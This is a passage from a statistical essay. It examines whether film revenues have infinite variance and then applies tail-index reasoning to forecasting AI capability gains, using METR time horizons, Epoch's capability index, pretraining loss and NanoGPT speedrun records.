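The standard error is about α/√k, where k is the number of films above the threshold. De Vany and Walls say that about 8% of films earn more than $40 million, which would be about 160 of their films and give a standard error of 0.15. *Demand stochastics, supply adaptation, and the distribution of film earnings* (Walls, 2005) counts 206 of the same 2,015 films above $45 million, which suggests about 250 above $40 million and a standard error of 0.12. Either way, the estimate of 1.91 is less than one standard error from 2. Telling 1.91 from 2 would take about 1,800 tail observations, nearly the entire sample.

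The evidence for infinite variance is a little stronger for star films. Between a quarter and a half of them earned more than $40 million, so 2 is between one and a half and two standard errors above their estimated tail exponent of 1.72. The estimate for the other films is 2.26, but the evidence that their exponent is above 2 is no stronger than the evidence that the exponent for star films is below 2.

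De Vany and Walls also report that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the Pareto distribution, and they call the fit "extraordinary" from $40 million to $250 million. The fit is worse above that range. If the fitted curve were right, about 3% of the films in the tail, or between five and eight films, would have earned more than $250 million. None did, and the chance of that under the fitted curve is below 1%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not detect the shortfall, because it creates a gap of only 0.03 between the fitted and observed curves, and with 160 films the test rejects only if the gap is roughly 0.1 or more. If the true α were 2.2, two standard errors higher, the chance of seeing no such films would rise to about 6%, but the variance would be finite.

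When averaging film revenues, it hardly matters whether the index α is above or below 2. At α = 1.91, halving the error of the mean takes about 4.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times when the variance is finite. De Vany and Walls's data show clearly that few films earn close to the mean, but are much weaker evidence that the mean's standard error is infinite.

### Profits and the price of a star

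Profits appear to have much heavier tails than revenues. For films that made more than $10 million in profit, De Vany and Walls estimate α = 1.357 overall, 1.261 for films with stars, and 1.505 for films without them. At α = 1.357, halving the error of a sample mean would take about 14 times as much data.

These figures probably overstate the difference. Profit here is half of revenue, minus the budget, and subtracting a limited budget can't change how fast the far tail falls. If revenue has a tail index of 1.91, profit must eventually have the same index. But the subtraction does distort an estimate made near the threshold. Suppose that revenues above $40 million follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.91 exactly, and that every film costs $10 million. Profits above $10 million then give a fitted index of about 1.24, although the true one is still 1.91. Subtracting the budget could therefore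 be enough on its own to produce a gap as large as the one De Vany and Walls found.

Their "theoretical mean profit" of $38 million for all films has a similar problem. It is calculated as αm/(α − 1) with m = $10 million, so it is the average only for films that made at least $10 million.

De Vany and Walls analyzed film profits again in 2004 and fitted a full stable distribution, the type of model described in the previous section. Walls (2005), in *Modeling Movie Success when 'Nobody Knows Anything'*, reports that the 2004 paper rejected the normal model for revenues, returns and profits, and calls one of its findings the "curse of the superstar". A studio that pays a star the full expected increase in revenue from hiring them will almost always lose money on the film, because a few huge hits pull up that average and the studio pays it in advance every time. This can happen whenever the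 mean is well above most outcomes, even if the variance is finite.

For 1,989 of the films, Walls then regressed the logarithm of revenue on the budget, the number of opening screens, the presence of a star and several other traits, and assumed the errors followed a symmetric stable distribution instead of a normal one. The estimated α of the errors was 1.84, with a standard error of 0.04, which is almost four standard errors below the normal distribution's value of 2. Compared with least squares, the estimated increase in revenue from having a star fell from 138% to 103%, and the estimated effect of a bigger budget rose.

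This is the most precise estimate below 2 in the film literature discussed here, but it describes the logarithm of revenue. If the errors in log revenue really had a power-law upper tail, revenue itself would have an infinite mean, which contradicts the 1999 paper. In a companion paper, *Modelling heavy tails and skewness in film returns*, Walls (2005) fitted the same regression with a distribution that allows skew, and the fitted distribution was skewed towards low revenues. The outliers that pull α below 2 are therefore probably mostly films that earned almost nothing for their budget and number of screens, not blockbusters.

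Walls later found, in *General stable models of the rate of return to Hollywood films*, that a skewed stable distribution fits films' rates of return (profit relative to cost) better than a normal or a symmetric stable one. The tail index rises with the budget, so the most extreme percentage returns come from low-budget films. That agrees with the 1999 data, where *The Brothers McMullen* grossed 417 times its production cost but earned only $3 million in gross profit.

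### Other curves through the same films

Several distributions with finite variance fit film revenues at least as well as the Pareto does, and Walls himself proposed some of them.

In his paper on demand and supply, Walls fitted a stretched exponential, in which P(X > x) = exp[−(x/x₀)^c]. With c = 1 this is an ordinary exponential, and a smaller c gives a heavier tail, but the variance is finite for every c. Walls estimated c = 0.747 for all 2,015 films. The curve explained 91% of the variation in revenue, compared with 31% for a straight power law. However, the power law was unlikely to fit the whole range, and De Vany and Walls had claimed it only for the top. Both percentages are also inflated because Walls fitted revenue against rank, and any smooth falling curve fits sorted data fairly well.

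The comparison is fairer for the 206 films above $45 million. The slope of log revenue against log rank was −0.401. Sinha and Pan explain that this slope, ignoring its sign, is the inverse of the tail index, so α is about 2.5. An α above 2 implies finite variance, whereas almost the same films gave an estimate of 1.91 in 1999. Even among these films, the points curve away from a straight line.

*Titanic* opened in December 1997, a year after the sample ended, and offers a rough test of both curves. It grossed about $600 million in North America, or roughly $370 million in the paper's dollars. The stretched exponential that Walls fitted to the hits implies that a film of that size should appear about once in 140 years. The 1999 Pareto implies one every four to six years, with a 3% to 10% chance of seeing none during the thirteen years of the sample. The true rate is probably somewhere between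 the two.

The log-normal is supported by the most data. Pan and Sinha (2010), in *The statistical laws of popularity*, studied 5,222 films that opened in American cinemas between 1999 and 2008, and found that a log-normal described the tail well in every year. In India and Japan, the log-normal fitted and they could reject the power law. They also fitted a power law to each year of the American data, choosing the threshold by the rule of Clauset and colleagues. The table converts their exponents to tail indices and sorts the years by threshold.

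| Year | Threshold ($ million) | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 28.5 | 1.09 |
| 2005 | 45.6 | 1.63 |
| 2000 | 48.8 | 1.55 |
| 2001 | 50.2 | 1.55 |
| 2006 | 52.3 | 1.85 |
| 2004 | 57.1 | 1.75 |
| 2003 | 95.6 | 2.52 |
| 2002 | 116.7 | 2.47 |
| 1999 | 126.9 | 2.95 |
| 2008 | 127.5 | 2.83 |

The estimate implies infinite variance in all six years with a threshold below $60 million and finite variance in all four years with a threshold above $90 million. A true power law would give about the same index at every threshold, whereas a log-normal would give a higher index at higher thresholds. De Vany and Walls chose the $40 million threshold that produced the index of 1.91 in their 1999 paper, and a higher threshold might well have given them a finite variance. Sinha and Raghavendra, in *Hollywood blockbusters and long-tailed distributions*, had earlier found a tail index of about 2, the boundary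 between infinite and finite variance, for films from 1997 to 2003.

Pan and Sinha also found that film revenues are bimodal, with many films earning very little, many earning a lot, and few in between. Two log-normals fit the data, one with 70% of the films and a median of about $100,000, and the other with 30% and a median of about $31 million. The two groups arise because studios release most films either in at most a hundred cinemas or in a few thousand. Pan and Sinha think the bimodality misled De Vany and Walls, who had rejected the log-normal after testing only a single one on a sample of about 300 films.

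Their two-part curve has a finite variance, but its mean, about $17.7 million, is almost fifty times its median of about $370,000. In the 1999 sample, which contained far fewer tiny releases, the mean was two and a half times the median.

Theories of audience behavior don't settle which distribution film revenues follow, because researchers have derived each proposed distribution from a different theory. De Vany and Walls derive a power law from self-reinforcing demand. Walls derives a stretched exponential by assuming that the effect of information fades until the audience runs out. Pan and Sinha derive a log-normal by treating the decision to see a film as a chain of independent choices whose probabilities multiply.

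### Whether the studios know something

The screenwriter William Goldman wrote that in Hollywood "nobody knows anything", and De Vany and Walls attribute this to infinite variance in film revenues. Some critics reply that the industry would not have made money for a century if nobody in it knew anything.

Sedgwick and Pokorny, in *Somebody Must Know Something!*, argue that economists should judge a studio by its whole portfolio and all of its income, about 80% of which now comes from outside cinemas. They estimate that the major studios earned an average return of 34.4% on their portfolios from 1988 to 2009. In the first half of that period, usually fewer than half of the films were profitable, but by 2009 about 90% were.

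This is strong evidence against the loss figures in the 1999 paper, which left out most of a modern film's income, but much weaker evidence about the tail. If income from television and streaming rises roughly in proportion to box-office revenue, adding it makes more films profitable and leaves the tail index unchanged. Portfolios also still work when the tail is heavy. At α = 1.91, averaging twenty independent films cuts the error to roughly 24% of the error for one film, compared with 22% when the variance is finite, if the large-sample rates apply to so few films. De Vany and Walls themselves end by suggesting that studios choose portfolios rather than single projects.

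The political economist James McMahon argues in *The Rise of a Confident Hollywood* (2013) that investors don't need to know what a film will earn, only to estimate with some confidence how it will rank against others. *Is Hollywood Running Out of Risk?* (Bichler and Nitzan, 2015) describes a measure of this from his doctoral thesis. It divides the revenue share of the top-earning tenth of films by that of the tenth that opened in the most cinemas, a proxy for what the studios expected. This ratio was between 2 and 3 until the late 1980s and has been close to 1 since the early 2000s. Bichler and Nitzan conclude that the big firms have "pretty much run out of risk", and they mock De Vany's statement that a film's expected revenue is "X plus or minus infinity".

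The ratio shows that studios have become good at picking the group of films that will earn the most, although showing a film in more cinemas also helps to raise its revenue. It doesn't show how much revenues vary within that group, or whether the films repay their budgets. Over the same period, the share of revenue that went to the top tenth of films rose from just over 40% to 80%.

Low-budget films, at least, can still earn far more than expected. The film-data researcher Stephen Follows reported in 2026 that *Obsession*, which cost about $750,000, had grossed $297 million worldwide, and that *Backrooms* had made $257 million on a budget of $10 million. *Obsession* has grossed about 400 times its cost, close to the record multiple in the 1984–96 sample, but with revenue in the hundreds of millions. Its makers had sold it to Focus Features for about $15 million eight months before release,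 taking a certain twentyfold return and giving up most of the gain. Follows chose these two films because they were extreme, so they can't be used to estimate a tail index, but they do suggest that the industry is still risky.

### From films to AI models

Film researchers had thousands of releases and still could not establish whether α was above or below 2. AI forecasters have far fewer cases, because at most a few dozen frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, appear each year.

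Films are also mostly separate projects. De Vany and Walls describe each one as a "one-off", and a hit in March does not improve another studio's film in June. AI developers build each model on earlier ones and share many methods, so one discovery can improve several companies' results at once. The limit theorems require independence, which is therefore a fair approximation for films but a poor one for AI models.

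A new model in an existing line is more like a sequel. Sequels in the 1999 data had a median revenue of $16.1 million, more than twice the median for all films. Their revenues were also less spread out: a sequel at the 75th percentile earned about six times as much as one at the 25th, compared with almost eighteen times for all films. If the comparison holds, gains from one version to the next should be easier to forecast than results for a new kind of system, and pooling the two would make the tail look heavier than it is for either group. Pan and Sinha's mixture of small and wide releases shows how much pooling can matter.

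The unit of measurement is a more basic difference. A dollar is the same for every film, and a studio can add up its dollars and spend them. Researchers invent the scales on which they score AI models, and changing the scale can make a variance finite or infinite. For example, the long tail of film revenues consists of blockbusters when revenue is measured in dollars, but of flops when it is measured in logarithms. Film economists can justify using dollars because investors care about dollars, but there is often no similar reason to prefer one scale for a benchmark score.

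The word-of-mouth mechanism may carry over to sales of AI products, because users copy one another and recommend what they like. We can test this with evidence on company revenues. The mechanism has no obvious counterpart in training runs or test scores, because having more users does not help a model solve a mathematics problem.

The hit probability is the method that transfers best to AI. A forecaster can fix a threshold on any capability measure and estimate the chance that the next model passes it, using computing power in place of the film budget. De Vany and Walls fitted their version to 2,015 yes-or-no outcomes. An AI version fitted to a few dozen outcomes would have much wider error bars, but they would be finite.

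## AI capability over time: trends, jumps and the choice of scale

The size of a jump in AI capability depends on the scale used to measure it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimates are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, an increase of 426 minutes on a linear scale or about 1.3 doublings on a logarithmic scale.

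Measured in minutes, that gain of 426 is larger than all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it is 1.3, compared with the 0.6 to 0.8 that the pace since 2024 would have produced in the same time. The share of METR's tasks completed rose by only about eight percentage points. METR's estimate of the horizon for an 80% success rate rose by about 40%, or half a doubling.

### How a change of scale can make a variance infinite

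Gains on a score out of 100 have a variance of at most 2,500 squared points, reached only if half are 0 and half are 100.

A time horizon has no built-in ceiling. Suppose each new record multiplies the horizon by a factor R, and the log-gain G = ln R follows an exponential distribution with mean m. An exponential distribution is not heavy-tailed. But

P(R > r) = P(G > ln r) = e^(−ln r / m) = r^(−1/m),

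which is a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index α = 1/m. The gain in minutes is the old horizon times (R − 1), and it has the same tail index.

| Average log-gain m | In doublings | Tail index of the gain in minutes | Variance in minutes | Mean in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 4 | finite | finite |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2 | infinite | finite |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.5 | infinite | finite |
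| 1 | 1.44 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Under the α = 1.5 distribution from earlier sections, each new record therefore adds slightly less than one doubling on average. A forecaster who averages the log-gains and converts back would expect the next record to multiply the horizon by 1.95, but the average factor is 3.

These results assume that log-gains are exponentially distributed. If log-gains were normal, the gains in minutes would be log-normal, and their variance would be finite however large the average step. If the log-gains themselves had a power-law tail, as film revenues do, the mean gain in minutes would be infinite. The estimate of α also depends on release habits. If developers had published a version halfway up the log scale before every record, each log-gain would have been half as big and α would have doubled from 1.5 to 3, with no change in the technology.

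Medians and exceedance probabilities do not have this problem. If the next model has a 10% chance of passing eight hours, it has the same chance of passing the corresponding value on any other scale that ranks models in the same order.

### The units of a capability index

Epoch AI, a research group, tries to supply a common unit with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model with capability C scores

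1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope s, and a computer then finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Shifting or rescaling all the capabilities together leaves the fit unchanged, so the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The spacing between models is also partly a convention. On a benchmark with slope 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, because of the shape of the assumed curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The ranking would hardly change, but a claim that progress has sped up depends on the spacing. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made the same complaint about human mental tests, arguing that psychologists assume ability has measurable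 units without checking.

In Epoch AI's published scores, thirteen models after GPT-3.5 set a new record, ending with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 7.2 points, with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 2.1. An exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, has a standard deviation equal to its mean. The standard deviation here is smaller than the mean, so the gains show no sign of a heavy tail on this scale.

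The same gains look different when measured in minutes. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly linearly with capability (R² = 0.85), by 3.69 for each unit of their original scale (about 24 ECI points). An average gain of 2.7 points is then an average log-gain of 0.42, and if the log-gains are exponential, the tail index in minutes is about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.7. A later Epoch AI list, which overlaps with the earlier one, has eight records between April 2025 and March 2026. Their average gain of 1.7 points gives an index of 3.7, with a standard error of 1.3. Both estimates are above 2, but neither by as much as two standard errors. The capability scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, more than twice as wide as the largest gain in the table.

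The people who build these measures mostly concede the point about units. Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and suggest comparing a difference in scores with the gap between two familiar models or converting it to time horizons. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa discussed misreadings of the time horizon in January 2026, and Alexander Barry examined in March how modelling choices affect the estimates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives 14 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with the 12 given above.

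There is a decent case for taking logarithms of the time horizon, because the time people need grows by multiples as tasks get harder, and one person may take ten times as long as another on the same job. Exponential growth in minutes may therefore partly reflect how long people take to do tasks. But employers pay by the hour, so an AI that can do a week's work instead of a day's may save them five times as much. Plain minutes are probably closer to what matters for a forecast of monetary value, and an infinite variance is possible on that scale.

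### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later data, added one observation and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the six months after the fitted data.

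On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. They brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

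A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that a line with a break always fits past data at least as well as a line without one. Testing on later data answers this objection, because the line with a break doesn't always forecast better. But forecasters can only draw a separate line for reasoning models after several of them have appeared, so Epoch's comparison tests how well they could have forecast after the jump, not whether they could have foreseen it.

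Part of the speed-up may come from the tests. Benchmark designers choose questions that separate the current best models, and since 2024 they have written many in mathematics and coding, where reasoning models are strong. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the statistical model allows for, steady progress will look like a speed-up. METR's task set also changes, from short coding tasks to longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about that point. Epoch notes that its three accelerating measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train on the results. WeirdML, the exception, allows five attempts and no outside tools, but has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

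Ho and colleagues find a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Their method also reported a break in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The 2024 break is more credible than those false-alarm rates suggest, because it coincides with a known change in training methods and the faster pace has lasted. ECI records rose about 15 points a year between spring 2025 and March 2026, close to the 16 that Ho and colleagues' faster slope implies.

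### The plateau that did not arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the time-horizon data fit a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

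Those errors are in squared minutes, whereas METR fitted its curve to logarithms. Missing a 160-minute model by 20% adds about 1,000 to the sum of squared minutes, while being wrong by a factor of a hundred about a model with a horizon of a few seconds can add almost nothing. The S-curve therefore fits the last few models very closely, and the rest have little effect on it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they also measured the error on the data they had fitted, because they had so few models.

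A simple S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of one and a half to two hours for the best models released around June 2025, the fitted inflection point, so the ceiling is below four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about three times that level.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last component passes its inflection, and then flattens. If the model is right, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and we cannot be sure from past data that the next one will. They present the model as a plausible alternative to continued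 exponential growth, which they also consider plausible.

So far the later evidence is against the dates. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, built on different benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), who replotted METR's graph of that version in November 2026, works with a trend of 29 points a year. When the paper came out, it was reasonable to think that base models had levelled off, but OpenAI's records show them improving quickly again from about that month. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws the same conclusion from those records.

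### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

Most of these measures rely on coding and mathematics. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what workers do, using over 60,000 ratings from people experienced in the work. They asked whether AI improves in "crashing waves", where models quickly go from nearly always failing a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, or as a "rising tide", where success rates increase across all tasks at once.

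The study covered tasks that an AI could plausibly make at least 10% faster, with up to two text-only examples written for each. Raters scored answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, which meant they matched an average worker, and 27% were better than that. For the leading models, success on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

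Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Making a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes per failure) by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated this slope on METR's data and got 1.08, four times as steep. They think the slopes differ mainly because METR's tasks more often have a definite right answer.

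The slope has a large effect on how big a jump looks. At a slope of 0.27, raising success from 60% to 66% on tasks of a given length multiplies the time horizon by ten. At METR's slope, a tenfold gain requires going from 60% to 82%. For a given spread of log-odds gains, the flatter slope makes the log-gains in time horizon four times as large and their tail index a quarter as high. That is why the study can report a time horizon that doubles every 2.7 months alongside a failure rate that takes over two years to halve. Mertens and colleagues are right to prefer the change in success rates as a measure of progress, because an almost flat curve would give very short doubling times with hardly any real improvement.

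The study is good evidence against sudden jumps in the average across office tasks. It is weaker evidence about any single task, because the average would also be smooth if thousands of tasks each became possible abruptly but at different dates. The tasks were self-contained, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words without opening files or using software. The leading models it covers predate the developments of 2026. The projection that models will complete most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030 assumes that the trend continues, and Mertens and colleagues call this projection an upper bound.

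### OpenAI's pretraining record

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection (pretraining), then train it on particular skills, often by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code and proposes the measure as a shared yardstick for AI developers. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

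Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one break to these data for METR, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss cannot fall below zero, so gains on this scale have a finite variance. They also show little about what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The jump of 2024 therefore appears in the ECI but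 not in the loss, whereas the trend in loss changed in 2026.

Some of the kink may be an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem and that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces, which could shift the numbers. According to the post, this probably doesn't explain the shape. It would take a sizeable error to change the slope so much. The post also notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

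### A rare draw or a new regime

If a jump in capability is a rare draw from an unchanged process, later gains return to their old size, starting from a higher level. If the process has changed, later gains are bigger too, and a forecaster who treats the jump as a rare draw will underestimate them for years.

The opposite mistake is to pool different kinds of gains, which can make the data look heavy-tailed when they aren't. Suppose four fifths of gains come from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a fifth from one with mean 7, roughly the contrast in OpenAI's record. About 4.8% of the pooled gains would be above 10, compared with 1.1% for a single exponential with the same mean of 2.2. Yet every part of the mixture has a finite variance. Clark made the same argument about cotton prices, as an alternative to Mandelbrot's infinite-variance explanation.

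The pattern across companies suggests that the speed-up that began in 2024 is a new regime. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) looks at each developer separately and finds that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reached Anthropic later. Independent rare draws would be unlikely to leave both companies with a lastingly faster pace.

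Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is a less clear case. Todd estimates that it represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but was about on trend on Epoch's. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance or an unusually large training run, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. With several more months of data, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits Anthropic's index well, so the jump and the faster pace may both be real.

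Detecting a change in the average gain would take data from many more releases. If quarterly log-gains were independent exponential draws, it would take about 17 quarters on each side of the break to distinguish a doubled average from an unchanged one at two standard errors. A sevenfold change would take only a handful. Separate figures for each company would help more than a single frontier line. Data on the computing power behind each model would also help, since a bigger budget and a better method can produce the same jump. The tests also need longer tasks. Todd estimates a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30, and the tail index depends on the largest values, which such a test cannot measure.

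*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation of the loss record that falls between the two. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slope is steep because of that backlog and should flatten when the backlog runs out. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach 0.70 in under five months at the recent slope, compared with almost three years at the old one.

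## Sizes of successive improvements: records in machine learning

Improvements in AI companies' models are hard to compare because new models combine better methods with bigger budgets, and capability indices have no natural unit. Some public contests avoid both problems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model in the least time, using the same data and eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss on a fixed text collection falls to 3.28. Lists of record times from such contests are the closest thing to a sample of improvement sizes in AI, though the sample isn't random.

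### What a list of records leaves out

A list of records includes only successful attempts. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a Yale student describes how a team of three tried about two dozen changes to the contest's training code. Most made the results worse, and the one that worked cut the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a related contest, where the score is the number of training steps. They lowered the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A forecaster can use such lists to guess the size of the next record, but not the result of the next experiment.

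Small gains also go unrecorded. Training runs differ by chance, and with eight runs of each version the Yale team could not detect an effect on the loss smaller than about 0.0014. Judging by the effect of shortening the training schedule, that difference in loss equals about 0.6 seconds of training, or 0.8% of the run. Some contests set an explicit cutoff. The rules in *record submissions* require a new entry to beat the leader's loss by at least 0.005, with statistical evidence.

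Leaving out small gains distorts the average more than the tail. If log-gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, and nobody reports gains below 0.8%, the reported gains average 1.8%. The index of a Pareto tail, however, is the same above any cutoff.

As with model releases, the size of each improvement also depends on how many changes one entry includes. The fifth NanoGPT record, one of the largest gains on the list, combined four separate changes to the model.

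Nor are records independent draws from one distribution. If every attempt were a fresh draw, the nth attempt would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, and the expected number of records after n attempts would be about ln n. Forty-one records would then take more than 10^17 attempts. Contestants do much better than that because each starts from the current record and changes something. (Some growth models keep the assumption of fresh draws by letting the number of attempts grow exponentially.)

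### The estimate of one in fifty

Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla made the first direct attempt to model the sizes of machine-learning records in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. Machine-learning benchmarks rarely have more than a dozen records each, so Erdil and Sevilla began with video game speedrunning, where players compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Their data cover 25 speedrunning categories with at least 50 records each, 1,731 records in all.

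If R(t) is the t-th record time in a category, their model is

ln ln(R(t)/R(t+1)) = a + b·ln t + noise,

where the noise is normal. The typical log-gain therefore shrinks as a power of the record number t, and individual gains scatter around it log-normally. Each category has its own a and b, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, so a short series can borrow information from the others. Across the first 50 records, b averaged −0.93, which means that the typical gain roughly halves each time the number of records doubles.

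Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the sizes of the 1,481 later improvements. By a squared-error measure, the model's error was 3.20%, barely better than the 3.33% from always predicting no improvement. By absolute error the gap was wider, 0.59% against 0.77%. Most of the squared error comes from a few very large improvements, which every model they tried predicted badly. Erdil and Sevilla also left sudden changes of trend out of the model because too few of the series contained one.

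They then applied the same approach to 435 machine-learning benchmarks with 1,552 improvements, recorded up to November 2021. Because the scores are error rates, they measured gains in log-odds instead of log-time. They estimated b at −0.57, a slower decline, and take this as a sign that the benchmarks were far from saturation. When they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, the model's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no improvement.

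That comparison is weak evidence for the model. The data contain only records, so every held-back case was an improvement and a forecast of zero was bound to be wrong. A version in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the work, reports no definitive evidence of power-law decay in machine learning.

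Erdil and Sevilla estimate a one in fifty chance of an improvement ten times larger than recent ones, based on the noise in their model. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, and a normal draw is more than two standard deviations above the mean about 2% of the time. Two standard deviations correspond to a factor of e², or 7.4, which they round to ten. About 2% of the model's actual errors were that large.

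A gain ten times the median is rarer. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 2.3 standard deviations above the median on a log scale and happens once in 94 draws. With the fitted standard deviation of 1.08, it happens once in 61. The mean gain is 1.8 times the median, so a gain ten times the mean is rarer still and should occur about once in 270 draws.

The one-in-fifty figure comes from a log-normal distribution, whose variance is finite, so it can't legitimately be converted into a tail index. The "power law" in the title describes how the typical gain shrinks with each record, not how often large gains occur. Solving 10^(−α) = 1/50 gives α = 1.7, which would imply infinite variance, but this assumes that "recent" gains sit at the minimum of a Pareto distribution. If they sit at the median instead, the same figure gives α = 1.4. A gain a hundred times larger than usual has a chance of one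 in 2,500 under the Pareto with α = 1.7, but about one in 100,000 under the fitted log-normal.

Whether the variance is finite depends on the scale used to measure gains. In the video-game model, the log-gain is log-normal, so its variance is finite. But the speed-up factor is e raised to the log-gain, and a log-normal tail falls too slowly for that factor to have even a finite mean. The minutes saved cannot exceed the old record, so their variance is finite. The infinite mean comes entirely from gains far larger than any in the data, so it is a property of the curve Erdil and Sevilla chose, not something they observed.

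### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's public code repository, lists the records. The list starts with a 45-minute run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's llm.c project in May 2024. The next eight times, in minutes, were 31.4, 24.9, 22.3, 15.2, 13.1, 12.0, 10.8 and 8.2, and contestants reached the last that November.

These give eight log-gains, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The largest is 0.38 (from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes), about 22% of the total. The largest of eight exponential draws would make up 34% of their total on average, so these gains show no sign of a heavy tail. An exponential fit implies that the speed-up factor has a tail index of 1/0.21, or about 4.7, and a finite variance. But the standard error is 1.7, so the range within two standard errors is 1.4 to 8.0, which includes indices of 2 or below, where the variance is infinite.

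The later records show how little the first nine settled.

| Records | Time at start and end (minutes) | Number of gains | Average log-gain | Implied tail index of the speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 | 45 to 8.2 | 8 | 0.213 | 4.7 |
| 10–21 | 8.2 to 2.93 | 12 | 0.086 | 12 |
| 22–41 | 3.01 to 2.35 | 20 | 0.013 | 80 |
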